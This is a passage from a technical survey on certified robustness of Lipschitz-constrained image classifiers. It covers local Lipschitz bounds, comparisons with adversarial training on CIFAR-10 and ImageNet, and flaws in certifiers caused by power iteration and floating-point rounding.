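In the worst case, the attacker flips the least robust pixels first. Suppose 100 correctly classified pixels each have a radius of 0.1, and ε is 0.2. Considered individually, no pixel is guaranteed to stay correct. But flipping each one uses at least 0.1² = 0.01 of a total budget of 0.2² = 0.04, so at most four can flip, and certified pixel accuracy is 96%.

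To measure the other side, Massena and colleagues attacked 500 images from a collection of pet photographs with three different attacks and kept the most damaging result for each image. The plotted curves are close together at small ε and move apart as ε grows. They give three reasons:

- The certificate is tight at small budgets, and doing well at larger ones requires a more robust but less accurate network.
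- As ε grows, the output movements that the certificate allows for become harder to produce with any real input.
- The attacks give only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

The remark about attacks describes the missed-error cause, and the remark about output movements describes a version of the gentle-slope cause. The certificate covers any movement of the output with length L · ε, including one that pushes forty scattered pixels just over their boundaries and leaves every other pixel unchanged. A real perturbation has to produce that pattern through the network, where neighbouring outputs depend on overlapping parts of the image. Flipping two or three pixels this way is much easier than flipping forty. The point about larger budgets explains why certified accuracy is low at those budgets, but a less accurate network does not by itself have a wider gap between accuracy under attack and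 certified accuracy.

A further experiment suggests that the Lipschitz certificate is somewhat loose. Massena and colleagues also certified pixels on the same network with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. At ε = 0.1, smoothing did better than the Lipschitz certificate, but only with more than 1,000 copies per image. The comparison is indirect because the vote defines a new classifier, whose decision boundary may differ from the original network's.

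### Raising the certificate with local estimates

A certificate at x does not need a constant for the whole input space. It is enough to know how steep the network is within a ball around x. If L_r is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant inside a ball of radius r, the certified radius is the smaller of

r and M / (√2 · L_r).

The certified radius is capped at r because L_r applies only inside the ball. In the opening example, where the formula has no √2, a ball of radius 0.5 has a local constant of 1.2. The formula gives 1.2 / 1.2 = 1.0, but the cap reduces the certified radius to 0.5. A ball of radius 1 gives the full 1.0. A ball large enough to include the steep region raises the constant back to 2 and lowers the certified radius to 0.6. An evaluator therefore tries several ball sizes and keeps the largest certified radius.

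Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute such bounds one layer at a time. For a ReLU network the method works as follows.

1. Bound how fast each neuron's input can change as the network's input changes.
2. Multiply that rate by r. This gives the range of values the neuron can receive anywhere in the ball.
3. If the whole range is positive, the ReLU's slope is exactly 1. If the whole range is negative, it is exactly 0. Otherwise it is somewhere between 0 and 1.
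4. Use these slopes to bound the Lipschitz constant up to the next layer, and repeat.

For instance, if a neuron's input is 0.6 at the centre of a ball and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, it stays between 0.2 and 1.0 within a radius of 0.2, so the neuron cannot switch off. Within a radius of 0.5, the input could fall as low as −0.4, so the neuron could switch off.

Their tests on random, untrained networks with 40 neurons per layer come close to measuring separately how loose the constant is and how gentle the slope is. The table compares the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants with two other upper bounds. LipSDP bounds the global constant by analysing all the layers together. The local bound covers a ball of radius 1 around one point.

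| Layers | Product of layer constants | LipSDP, whole input space | Local bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.3 | 3.77 | 4.57 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 1.95 | 2.07 |
| 15 | 1,209 | 3.91 | 6.21 |
| 20 | 5,187 | 3.19 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 24,404 | 2.11 | 1.32 |

At 20 layers, the product is at least 1,600 times the true constant. The region around the chosen point appears to be about 19 times less steep than the LipSDP bound, but this figure is only an estimate because the true global constant may be lower than 3.19. In the three shallower networks, the local bound was higher than the global one, presumably because working layer by layer loses some accuracy. Both bounds are valid inside the ball, so an evaluator can use the lower one.

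Xu and Sivaranjani also computed certificates for an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers, trained with a penalty on its gradients. The product of its layers' Lipschitz constants is 236.43. At 20 sampled points, the mean certified radius from local bounds was 6.14 times the mean radius from that product.

The gain would probably be smaller on a network with orthogonal layers. The factor of 6.14 comes from both a better calculation and local information, and a network that is 1-Lipschitz by construction would benefit much less from the better calculation. The sample of twenty points is also small, and no certificate could exceed 0.5, the radius of the largest ball.

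### Scores that equal the distance to the boundary

Engineers can try to build a network that is as steep as its Lipschitz constant allows, instead of analysing a finished one more closely. For a two-class network with a single 1-Lipschitz score, the absolute value of the score is a certified radius. Brau and colleagues explain that this radius is smaller than the true distance to the boundary wherever the score's slope is below 1. In a signed-distance classifier, the score is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, so the certified radius equals the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Any remaining gap between the two accuracies comes from the attack failing to find perturbations that exist.

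The simplest case is a linear classifier whose weight vector has length 1, as in the earlier example, where the score of 0.7 was also the input's ℓ2 distance to the boundary. A curved example is the score ‖x‖₂ − 1, which has the circle of radius 1 as its boundary. At the point (3, 4), the score is 4, and the nearest boundary point, (0.6, 0.8), is also 4 away. Halving the score changes no prediction and keeps the function 1-Lipschitz, but a certificate that still uses L = 1 shrinks from 4 to 2.

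Brau and colleagues show that a score equals the signed distance near the boundary if it is smooth and its slope has magnitude exactly 1 throughout a region containing the boundary. Without smoothness, this can fail. For example, suppose a score of one input a falls from 0.6 at a = 0 to 0.1 at a = 0.5, rises back to 0.6 at a = 1, and then falls to zero at a = 1.6. For negative a, it keeps rising as a decreases. The slope has magnitude 1 everywhere except at the two turning points, but at a = 0 the certified radius is 0.6 and the nearest error is 1.6 away.

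Orthogonal layers with MaxMin can produce turning points like these, so preserving the gradient's length does not guarantee a tight certificate. The same dip can also make the attack fail. PGD with small steps moves from 0 to 0.5 and stays there because the score rises on both sides.

Making a classifier's score equal to the distance to its decision boundary doesn't move the boundary. If the boundary passes close to most images, a signed-distance classifier has small certified radii, and its certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are equally low.

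### Telling the causes apart

A stronger attack can reduce only the part of the gap that comes from missed errors. In the opening example, it can lower the upper end from 1.25 to 1.00 but no lower. The evaluator would then see an interval from 0.30 to 1.00 and would not know whether the attack had found the nearest error or had just stopped improving. Failing to find a closer error, however long the search, does not prove that the rest of the gap comes from the certificate.

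Gradients can help rule out a loose Lipschitz constant. The largest singular value of the network's derivative at any input is a lower bound on the true constant, so if this value is close to the computed constant at some input, the computed constant is nearly exact. Anil and colleagues made this check on MNIST networks built to have a constant of at most 10. On the training images, the largest singular value came close to 10 for the GroupSort network, so its bound was nearly exact. For the ReLU network, it reached only about 8. The ReLU network's bound may be up to 25% too high, or the network may be steeper somewhere away from the training images.

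Measuring the gradient at an image cannot establish that the network's output changes slowly everywhere around it, because the network may be steeper between the image and the decision boundary. Ruling that out requires an upper bound on the gradient's size over the whole ball, such as the one Xu and Sivaranjani compute.

Exact verification deals with all three causes. A complete verifier takes a network, an input and a budget, and either proves that no error exists within the budget or returns one. Brau and colleagues note that a binary search over the budget, like the one described for PGD, then gives the distance to the nearest error to any desired precision.

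The obstacle to exact verification is computation time. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* lists about 100,000 seconds (28 hours) for certifying the CIFAR-10 test set with a method based on mixed-integer programming, which exact verifiers also use, compared with 8 seconds for certifying SortNet.

An evaluator who needs results at only one budget can skip most of that work, because the verifier only has to check images that lack a certificate and survive the attack. For the large network of Li and colleagues, that is about 586 of the 10,000 test images.

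## The size of the Lipschitz constant, and the comparison with adversarial training

Many Lipschitz-constrained networks have L = 1, but the certificate works for any L. Chiron and colleagues trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 with eight values of L, from 1 to 128, and found that L strongly affected ordinary accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. They also attacked adversarially trained networks in the same way, which allows a comparison of the two approaches.

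### Accuracy from L = 1 to L = 128

The architecture is a version of ResNet-18, a common image network, with orthogonal convolutions and the MaxMin activation. To allow a Lipschitz constant of L, Chiron and colleagues scale each of its 18 layers by L^(1/18), which is about 1.21 for L = 32. They used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for AutoAttack and 36/255 (about 0.14) for certified accuracy. The table gives averages over three training runs for five of the eight values.

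| L | Accuracy, no attack | AutoAttack, budget 0.5 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |

Ordinary accuracy rises with L, but the correctly classified images become less robust. AutoAttack fails on 75% of them at L = 1 and on 37% at L = 128, while the share with a certificate at 36/255 drops from 89% to less than 1%. Multiplying ordinary accuracy by the first share gives attacked accuracy, and multiplying it by the second gives certified accuracy. Both are highest at L = 4, though the true peak may be at L = 2 or L = 8, which are not in the table.

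The value of L matters because networks are trained with cross-entropy, which depends on the scale of the logits. The architecture alone would not explain the difference, since the one with L = 128 can represent every classifier that the one with L = 4 can, with logits 32 times as large, and rescaling the logits does not change the certified radius. Training with a constant of L is essentially the same as training a 1-Lipschitz network at a temperature of 1/L, so Chiron and colleagues drop the temperature and vary only L.

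An image needs a margin of about 0.2 · L for a certified radius of 36/255. The next table shows how strongly cross-entropy still pushes the margin up at that margin, using the earlier formula for a single rival class and no offset.

| L | Margin needed for 36/255 | Strength of the push at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 6.4 | 0.002 |
| 128 | 25.6 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

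With L = 1, an image that the network misclassifies by 0.20 gets a push of 0.55, hardly more than the 0.45 in the table, so training gives errors little priority and ordinary accuracy suffers. With L = 128, the push fades long before the margin reaches 25.6, so almost no image gets a certificate. L = 4 is a compromise, where an image misclassified by 0.80 gets a push of 0.69, more than twice the push on an image whose margin is just large enough for a certificate.

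Even a constraint too loose to certify much can make a network harder to attack. An unconstrained ResNet-18 in the same study had 92.95% ordinary accuracy but 0.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network with L = 128 was 32.76% accurate under AutoAttack, and its ordinary accuracy was 4.4 percentage points lower than the ResNet-18's.

### What the two budgets allow

At L = 1, accuracy under attack is lower than certified accuracy. This is possible only because the attack's perturbation budget was about three and a half times as large as the certificate's. With equal budgets, accuracy under attack could not be lower than certified accuracy.

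The figures still bound the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.5. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so at L = 128 it is at most 0.77% at 0.5. Accuracy under attack there is 32.76%, so the gap is between 31.99 and 32.76 points. At L = 32, the same subtraction gives a gap of at least 11.1 points. At L = 16 and below, the result is negative, so it provides no useful lower bound.

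For L = 128, the gap should also be at least 32 points at 36/255, because a well-run attack breaks no more images with the smaller budget. The certificate is therefore almost useless as an estimate of this network's robustness. Certifying an image at radius 0.5 would require a margin of about 90, and training with cross-entropy does almost nothing to produce a margin that large.

Lai and colleagues avoided the mismatch by running AutoAttack at the same ℓ2 budgets as their certificates. Their network, a medium-sized BRONet, has 81.1% accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images.

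| ℓ2 budget | Certified | AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 |

On CIFAR-100, the gap grew from 7.3 to 16.1 points over the same budgets. So even a network trained to have large certified radii can have a wide gap, though at 36/255 this network's gap is far smaller than the gap at L = 128.

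### Setting L by calibration

The main purpose of the study was to find L without training a separate network for each candidate value. The method, LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training), uses calibration, which is the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy. If a calibrated network gives 100 predictions a confidence of 80% each, about 80 of them are correct.

A small L keeps the logits close together, so the network is underconfident. At L = 1, the average confidence was about 40%, although 63% of the predictions were correct. At L = 128, the average confidence was about 94%, and the accuracy was 88.55%. Confidence and accuracy should match at some L between 1 and 128.

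LiST searches for that point during training:

1. Set aside a tenth of the training images as a calibration set.
2. After each pass through the other images, find the temperature T that would best calibrate the network if it divided the logits. A value above 1 means the network is overconfident.
3. Replace L with L/T, rescale the layers to match, and continue training. For example, an L of 40 and a T of 1.25 give a new L of 32.
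4. Stop when L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 passes. On CIFAR-10, this took about 2,200 passes.
5. Fix L, return the calibration images to the training set, and train for another 100 passes.

On CIFAR-10, searches that started from values between 0.01 and 10 ended within about 3% of one another, near L = 34.66. The search ended at 24.96 on CIFAR-100 and 14.72 on Tiny-ImageNet, so the value found on one dataset does not carry over to another.

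Unlike temperature scaling of a finished network, LiST can change the certified radii, because it changes L while the network is still learning.

The study reports two different results for what seems to be the same setting, LiST on CIFAR-10 without an offset.

| Where the result appears | Accuracy, no attack | AutoAttack, 0.5 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 86.59% | 43.29% | 34.52% |
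| Comparison of training-set sizes, L = 34.66 | 86.89% | 41.51% | 25.78% |

The certified accuracies differ by almost 9 points, about five times the standard deviation across runs reported in the main comparison. Chiron and colleagues do not explain the difference. The runs in the main comparison may have ended at a smaller L. Interpolating between the networks with L fixed at 16 and 32 gives an L of about 26 or 27 for both robustness figures in the first row. Neither certified accuracy is a reliable figure for the method until someone resolves the discrepancy.

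On either set of figures, calibration did not select the most robust network. The fixed network with L = 4 had at least 8 points more accuracy under attack and 27 points more certified accuracy than the calibrated one. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion does not necessarily maximise certified robustness, and use the loss offset to increase it. With an offset of 3, LiST reached 53.04% accuracy under attack, 63.06% certified accuracy and 76.93% ordinary accuracy.

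That is about one point higher than L = 4 on each robustness measure and about one point lower in ordinary accuracy. Calibration improved more clearly, with the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy falling from 13.46 to 1.17 points. An engineer still has to choose the offset, but no longer has to search over L.

### Adversarial training in the same study

The two adversarially trained networks are ordinary ResNet-18s, one trained on images perturbed by PGD and the other trained with CAAT, a method from research on attacks that target a network's confidence.

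| Training | Accuracy, no attack | AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 86.99% | 61.88% | no certificate |
| CAAT | 88.83% | 58.08% | no certificate |
| LiST with an offset of 3 | 76.93% | 53.04% | 63.06% |

The network trained with PGD beat the most robust Lipschitz network listed by 8.8 points under attack and by 10.1 points in ordinary accuracy. The attack results are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, so they do not prove which network is more robust. But a stronger attack would have to break at least another 8.8% of the test images on the PGD-trained network to reverse the ranking at 0.5. AutoAttack has missed that many errors before on a network with clear signs of gradient masking, but nothing reported here suggests gradient masking in the PGD-trained network.

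The Lipschitz network's advantage is its certificate, which guarantees that no attack with a budget of 36/255 can reduce its accuracy below 63.06%, provided that the bound on L is valid. The PGD-trained network may well be more accurate at that budget, since it kept 61.88% at the much larger budget of 0.5, but it has no proven minimum accuracy. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 63.06% is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy at 36/255 and 61.88% is an upper bound at 0.5.

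The sizes of these differences apply only to this study. The two kinds of network differ in more than the constraint, and the Lipschitz networks trained for about 2,200 passes and the adversarially trained ones for 200. Stronger networks of both kinds also exist.

### The best certified results

Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt architecture holds most of the best certified results in ℓ2. The table compares it on CIFAR-10 with BRONet and Prach and Lampert's AOL network. Some of the networks were also trained on images generated by diffusion models.

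| Network | Generated images | No attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
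| LipNeXt, 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These certified accuracies can be compared within each column if the networks had the same training data. LiST's 63.06% is comparable to the results at 36/255 for networks trained without generated images, and is about 10 points below the larger LipNeXt. AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among the networks trained without generated images, but it has the lowest ordinary accuracy in the table.

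On ImageNet, LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 1, compared with 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each budget. The one for a budget of 1 had 41.0% ordinary accuracy, while the one that certified 41.2% of images at 36/255 had 57.0%.

### What more training data adds

Generated images helped most at the larger budgets. For the LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters, they raised ordinary accuracy by 3.2 points, certified accuracy at 36/255 by 6.0 points and certified accuracy at 108/255 by 11.6 points. BRONet's gains were similar. The choice of layer mattered much less. Lai and colleagues tried seven kinds of Lipschitz layer in one design with the same generated images, adjusting the number of layers to fit in memory, and certified accuracy at 36/255 varied only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

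More data also makes larger networks worthwhile. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, a further doubling of the network's size improved every accuracy figure.

Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy. Chiron and colleagues' results are roughly consistent with this. When they trained LiST on 10,000 images, it settled at L = 15.71 and certified 37.58% at 36/255. Their fixed network with L = 16, trained on all 50,000 images, certified 47.20%. The gain is almost 10 points over 2.3 doublings, or about 4 points per doubling.

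The comparison between 10,000 and 50,000 images has to hold L nearly constant. If LiST sets L in both cases, moving to the larger set lowers certified accuracy from 37.58% to 25.78%, because L rises to 34.66. Ordinary accuracy rises from 77.36% to 86.89%.

The rule of 5% per doubling does not extend to generated images. Lai and colleagues added 4 million of them to CIFAR-10, making the training set about 81 times as large, or 6.3 doublings. The rule predicts a gain of more than 30 points, but BRONet gained between 8 and 12, depending on the budget. Either generated images help less than real ones, or each doubling helps less as the set grows.

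Adversarial training also benefits from generated images and faces diminishing returns. According to Brau and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 network reached 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The trend fitted in that work levels off at about 90%, and reaching that accuracy would take around 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many.

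### The best attacked results, and what they can be compared with

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results of 186 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench ranking. The top network in each category uses the method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which is applied after adversarial training and suppresses small variations of the network's internal values around their mean. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. Since both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, part of the increase could come from AutoAttack missing more errors on the modified network.

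| Images | Norm and budget | Accuracy, no attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, so better ones may exist outside it. For CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, Bunzel found a mean accuracy under attack of 76.36% across 20 networks, and the PGD-trained network of Chiron and colleagues is well below even this average. The 20 networks had a mean ordinary accuracy of 91.79%, slightly below the 92.7% of the largest LipNeXt in the CIFAR-10 table. A Lipschitz constraint therefore need not reduce ordinary accuracy more than adversarial training does, although LipNeXt needed generated images and 512 million parameters to reach 92.7%.

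The ℓ2 records for robustness are harder to compare. LipNeXt's 55.8% is a lower bound on robust accuracy at radius 108/255 (about 0.42), while the adversarially trained network's 87.28% is an upper bound at 0.5. LipNeXt's certified accuracy can be at most 55.8% at 0.5, so the two records differ by at least 31 points at that radius. This gap is between a lower bound and an upper bound, so it does not measure the difference in robustness. Running AutoAttack on LipNeXt at 0.5 would give an upper bound for both networks at the same radius.

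Lai and colleagues compare a Lipschitz network with adversarial training in ℓ∞. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, their large BRONet kept 21.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far below the record of 75.28%. BRONet was trained for ℓ2 certificates, so this result is only weak evidence about Lipschitz networks built for ℓ∞.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, BRONet kept 68.8% accuracy under attack. A network trained with STAPS, a method for ℓ∞ certificates, kept 65.9% and had a certified accuracy of 62.7%. BRONet's guarantee is weaker. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of about 0.435 to cover this ℓ∞ budget, and BRONet's certified accuracy is 42.5% at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between about 40% and 68.8%, while the STAPS network's is between 62.7% and 65.9%, so these results do not determine which network is more robust.

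The ImageNet records are the furthest apart. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to about 6.1, while LipNeXt's certificates use an ℓ2 budget of 1. The 62.12% and the 22.4% therefore measure robustness to very different sets of perturbations.

SortNet, the ℓ∞ network described earlier, allows a firmer comparison on CIFAR-10 because it was tested at a budget of 8/255, where it kept 41.50% accuracy under PGD. SortNet could be the more robust network at this budget only if the record of 75.28% overstates the other network's true robust accuracy by at least 33.8 points.

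## Using attacks to test whether a certificate is valid

The comparisons so far assume that each certificate is valid. An attack can refute a certificate by finding an input within the certified radius that the same network classifies differently from the original input, which means that the proof, the Lipschitz constant or the code is wrong. Across a test set, at least one certificate is false if certified accuracy is higher than attacked accuracy at the same budget and in the same norm.

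Failing to find an error within the certified radius is much weaker evidence than finding one. The attack may have missed an error, or the Lipschitz constant may be wrong even though no error lies within the radius. In an earlier example, an image had a valid certified radius of 0.30, and its nearest error was at a distance of 1.00. If a bug made the constant three times too small, the certifier would report a radius of 0.90, and even a perfect attack would find no error within that radius. The same bug could produce false certificates on other images.

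### Errors that attacks cannot find

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with known errors that attacks did not find. For each chosen input, they picked a random perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit and trained the network to misclassify the perturbed input by a small margin. They used adversarial training to remove other errors that an attack could find, and discarded any planted error that a stronger attack still exposed. This left 206 hidden errors in 26 networks.

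Testing verifiers on these networks revealed bugs in three established ones: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Such bugs are hard to notice otherwise. In a 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set where no competitor could find a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

The competition has since adopted the hidden-error test. Every problem in the 2025 test had a counterexample, so *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) treats any claimed proof as a likely bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes the test again and adds a residual network.

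A Lipschitz certifier could pass this test simply because its bound for these networks is too loose to certify anything. A better test would use a network whose nearest error is at a known distance. The 784-pixel linear classifier from an earlier section has its boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 0.7 from the example image, so a certifier that reports a larger radius for that image is wrong.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

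Many certifiers compute each layer's spectral norm with power iteration, which approaches the norm from below. After each round, it estimates the norm as ‖Wv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which the layer's weight matrix W stretches the current vector v.

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value, and repeats this n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. The 2ⁿ-th root of the result is an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original W. The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the rest.

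For example, let W double the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged, so that its spectral norm is 2.

| Rounds | Power iteration, starting from (1, 3) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.140 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.709 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.974 | 2.001 |

Stopping power iteration after one round makes the certified radius 17% too large for a single layer. With five such layers in sequence, the radius is 2.2 times the correct value. If power iteration starts from the vector (0, 1), its estimate of the spectral norm stays at 1 no matter how many rounds it runs.

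In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration matched the reference value to numerical precision in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Power iteration is slowest when the two largest singular values are nearly equal. In that case, an estimate stuck at the second-largest value is only slightly too low, but small errors still compound across layers.

Gram iteration gives an upper bound only if the code implements it correctly. The matrix entries grow so fast that the code must rescale the matrix in each round and undo the rescaling at the end. For convolutions, the original method assumes the image's edges wrap around, whereas most image networks pad the edges with a constant. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) covers both cases and proves the upper bound for a wider class of matrix norms.

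### Flaws in a published certifier

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three flaws in the certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published for their globally robust networks, known as GloRo. The certifier bounds how fast each margin can change and adds an extra output class, which is meant to score highest whenever the prediction has no certificate at the chosen ε.

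The first was in the code for power iteration. After each round, the code divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, which avoids dividing by zero. If the layer's weights are small enough, the length is less than 10⁻⁹, so the division shrinks the vector too much. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the code returned a Lipschitz constant of about 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, which is 6% too low.

An adversary can make this error far larger. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel out, so the network's predictions and true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but GloRo's computed constants became tiny. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, GloRo reported a certified accuracy of 98.42%.

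Attacks within that budget then succeeded on 8,682 certified images from the 10,000-image test set. Even if these include every image the network originally misclassified, its true robust accuracy is at most about 13%. Someone could publish such a network with an inflated claim of robustness, and checking it with GloRo would appear to confirm the claim.

The second flaw concerned ties. When computing the extra class's score, the code should have excluded only the top class from the comparison, but it excluded every class whose logit equalled the highest. If all the logits are equal, no class is left to compare, and GloRo certifies the prediction at any budget, even though the input is exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

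The third flaw came from rounding. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, GloRo computed a Lipschitz constant of zero and certified every prediction at every budget.

### What a formally verified certifier guarantees

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. They proved that if the program certifies an output at ε, no perturbation of length up to ε changes the predicted class of any input that produces that output. The program uses Gram iteration, calculates with exact fractions and rounds square roots upwards.

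The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra. It covers fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms and assumes the network calculates with real numbers.

On an MNIST network trained with GloRo's method, the verified program certified 95.74% of predictions at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's own code. GloRo's flaws therefore had almost no effect on this network, whose weights nobody had manipulated. The share of predictions that stayed unchanged under FGSM, PGD and a related attack was only 1.72 percentage points higher than the share the program had certified. However, the norms needed for the guarantee were slow to compute, taking 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

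### Rounding in the certified radius

A certificate's proof usually treats every quantity as a real number, but computers round most results. If the rounding makes the computed radius slightly larger than the true one, an error may lie in between. PGD is too coarse to find it, so Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, designed a more precise search:

1. Find the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest.
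2. Move in that direction by the computed radius.
3. Try many neighbouring floating-point values and keep any that change the prediction without exceeding the radius.

Two tests measured a perturbation's length in different ways. The lenient test used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can make the perturbation seem shorter than it is. The strict test used a guaranteed upper bound on the length.

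| Certificate under attack | Success, lenient test | Success, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear SVMs on pairs of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Small neural network, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| Ordinary neural network, mixed-integer programming | 15.83% | not tested |
| Randomised smoothing on MNIST | up to 21.11% | not tested |

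A sound certificate would give 0% in every row except the last, where the method allows a failure probability of 0.1%. The strict results are the clearest refutations. The linear classifiers are also the closest to this report's subject, because their radius is the size of the score divided by the exact Lipschitz constant. Using the exact constant leaves no slack to absorb rounding.

The attack succeeds just inside the computed radius, and the rounding error can be as small as the thirteenth decimal place. Jin and colleagues also made the two tests on neural network verifiers deliberately hard by first finding an adversarial image and then asking the verifier to certify exactly the distance to that image. These success rates therefore do not mean that ordinary attacks would break the same share of certificates at a fixed budget.

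Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the rounding error depends on the network and the input. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with inputs in the billions whose error reached about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain the true value. The lower end of the final range is a safe radius. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

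### Rounding in the network itself

Even a certifier that calculates exactly can issue a false certificate if the network it certifies rounds its own calculations. Lipschitz certificates usually cover less than the distance to the nearest error, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that this slack does not always absorb the rounding. Murray tested the verified certifier on three networks running in 32-bit arithmetic.

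Murray first searched for any counterexample at all. The search started from test images, crossed the decision boundary and then closed in on it, stopping after 30 counterexamples for each network. Their radii were about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice, but the counterexamples refute the claim that the certificates hold for the network as it actually runs.

A second search used unmodified test images at the usual ℓ2 budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. PGD found no counterexample among images stored with 256 levels. Murray attributes this to these networks' tiny rounding errors, which the certifier does not check.

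He then built networks with large rounding errors. In the MNIST network, he added 1,000,000 to the input of every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this leaves the certificates unchanged. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.34 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0.3125.

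The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the usual budget. PGD refuted 24 of those certificates. After similar changes, it refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those issued). These counts are lower bounds because PGD may have missed some invalid certificates.

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as it runs is not a Lipschitz function. Murray therefore keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and adds an allowance for rounding. An input x gets a certificate if, for every rival class,

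computed margin at x > L_m · ε + E_x + E_ball,

where the margin is the top class's lead over that rival and L_m is its Lipschitz constant. E_x is an upper bound on the margin's rounding error at x, and E_ball is an upper bound on that error anywhere within ε of x. Going from the computed margin at x to the exact one costs at most E_x. Moving to another input within ε costs at most L_m · ε, and returning to the computed margin there costs at most E_ball.

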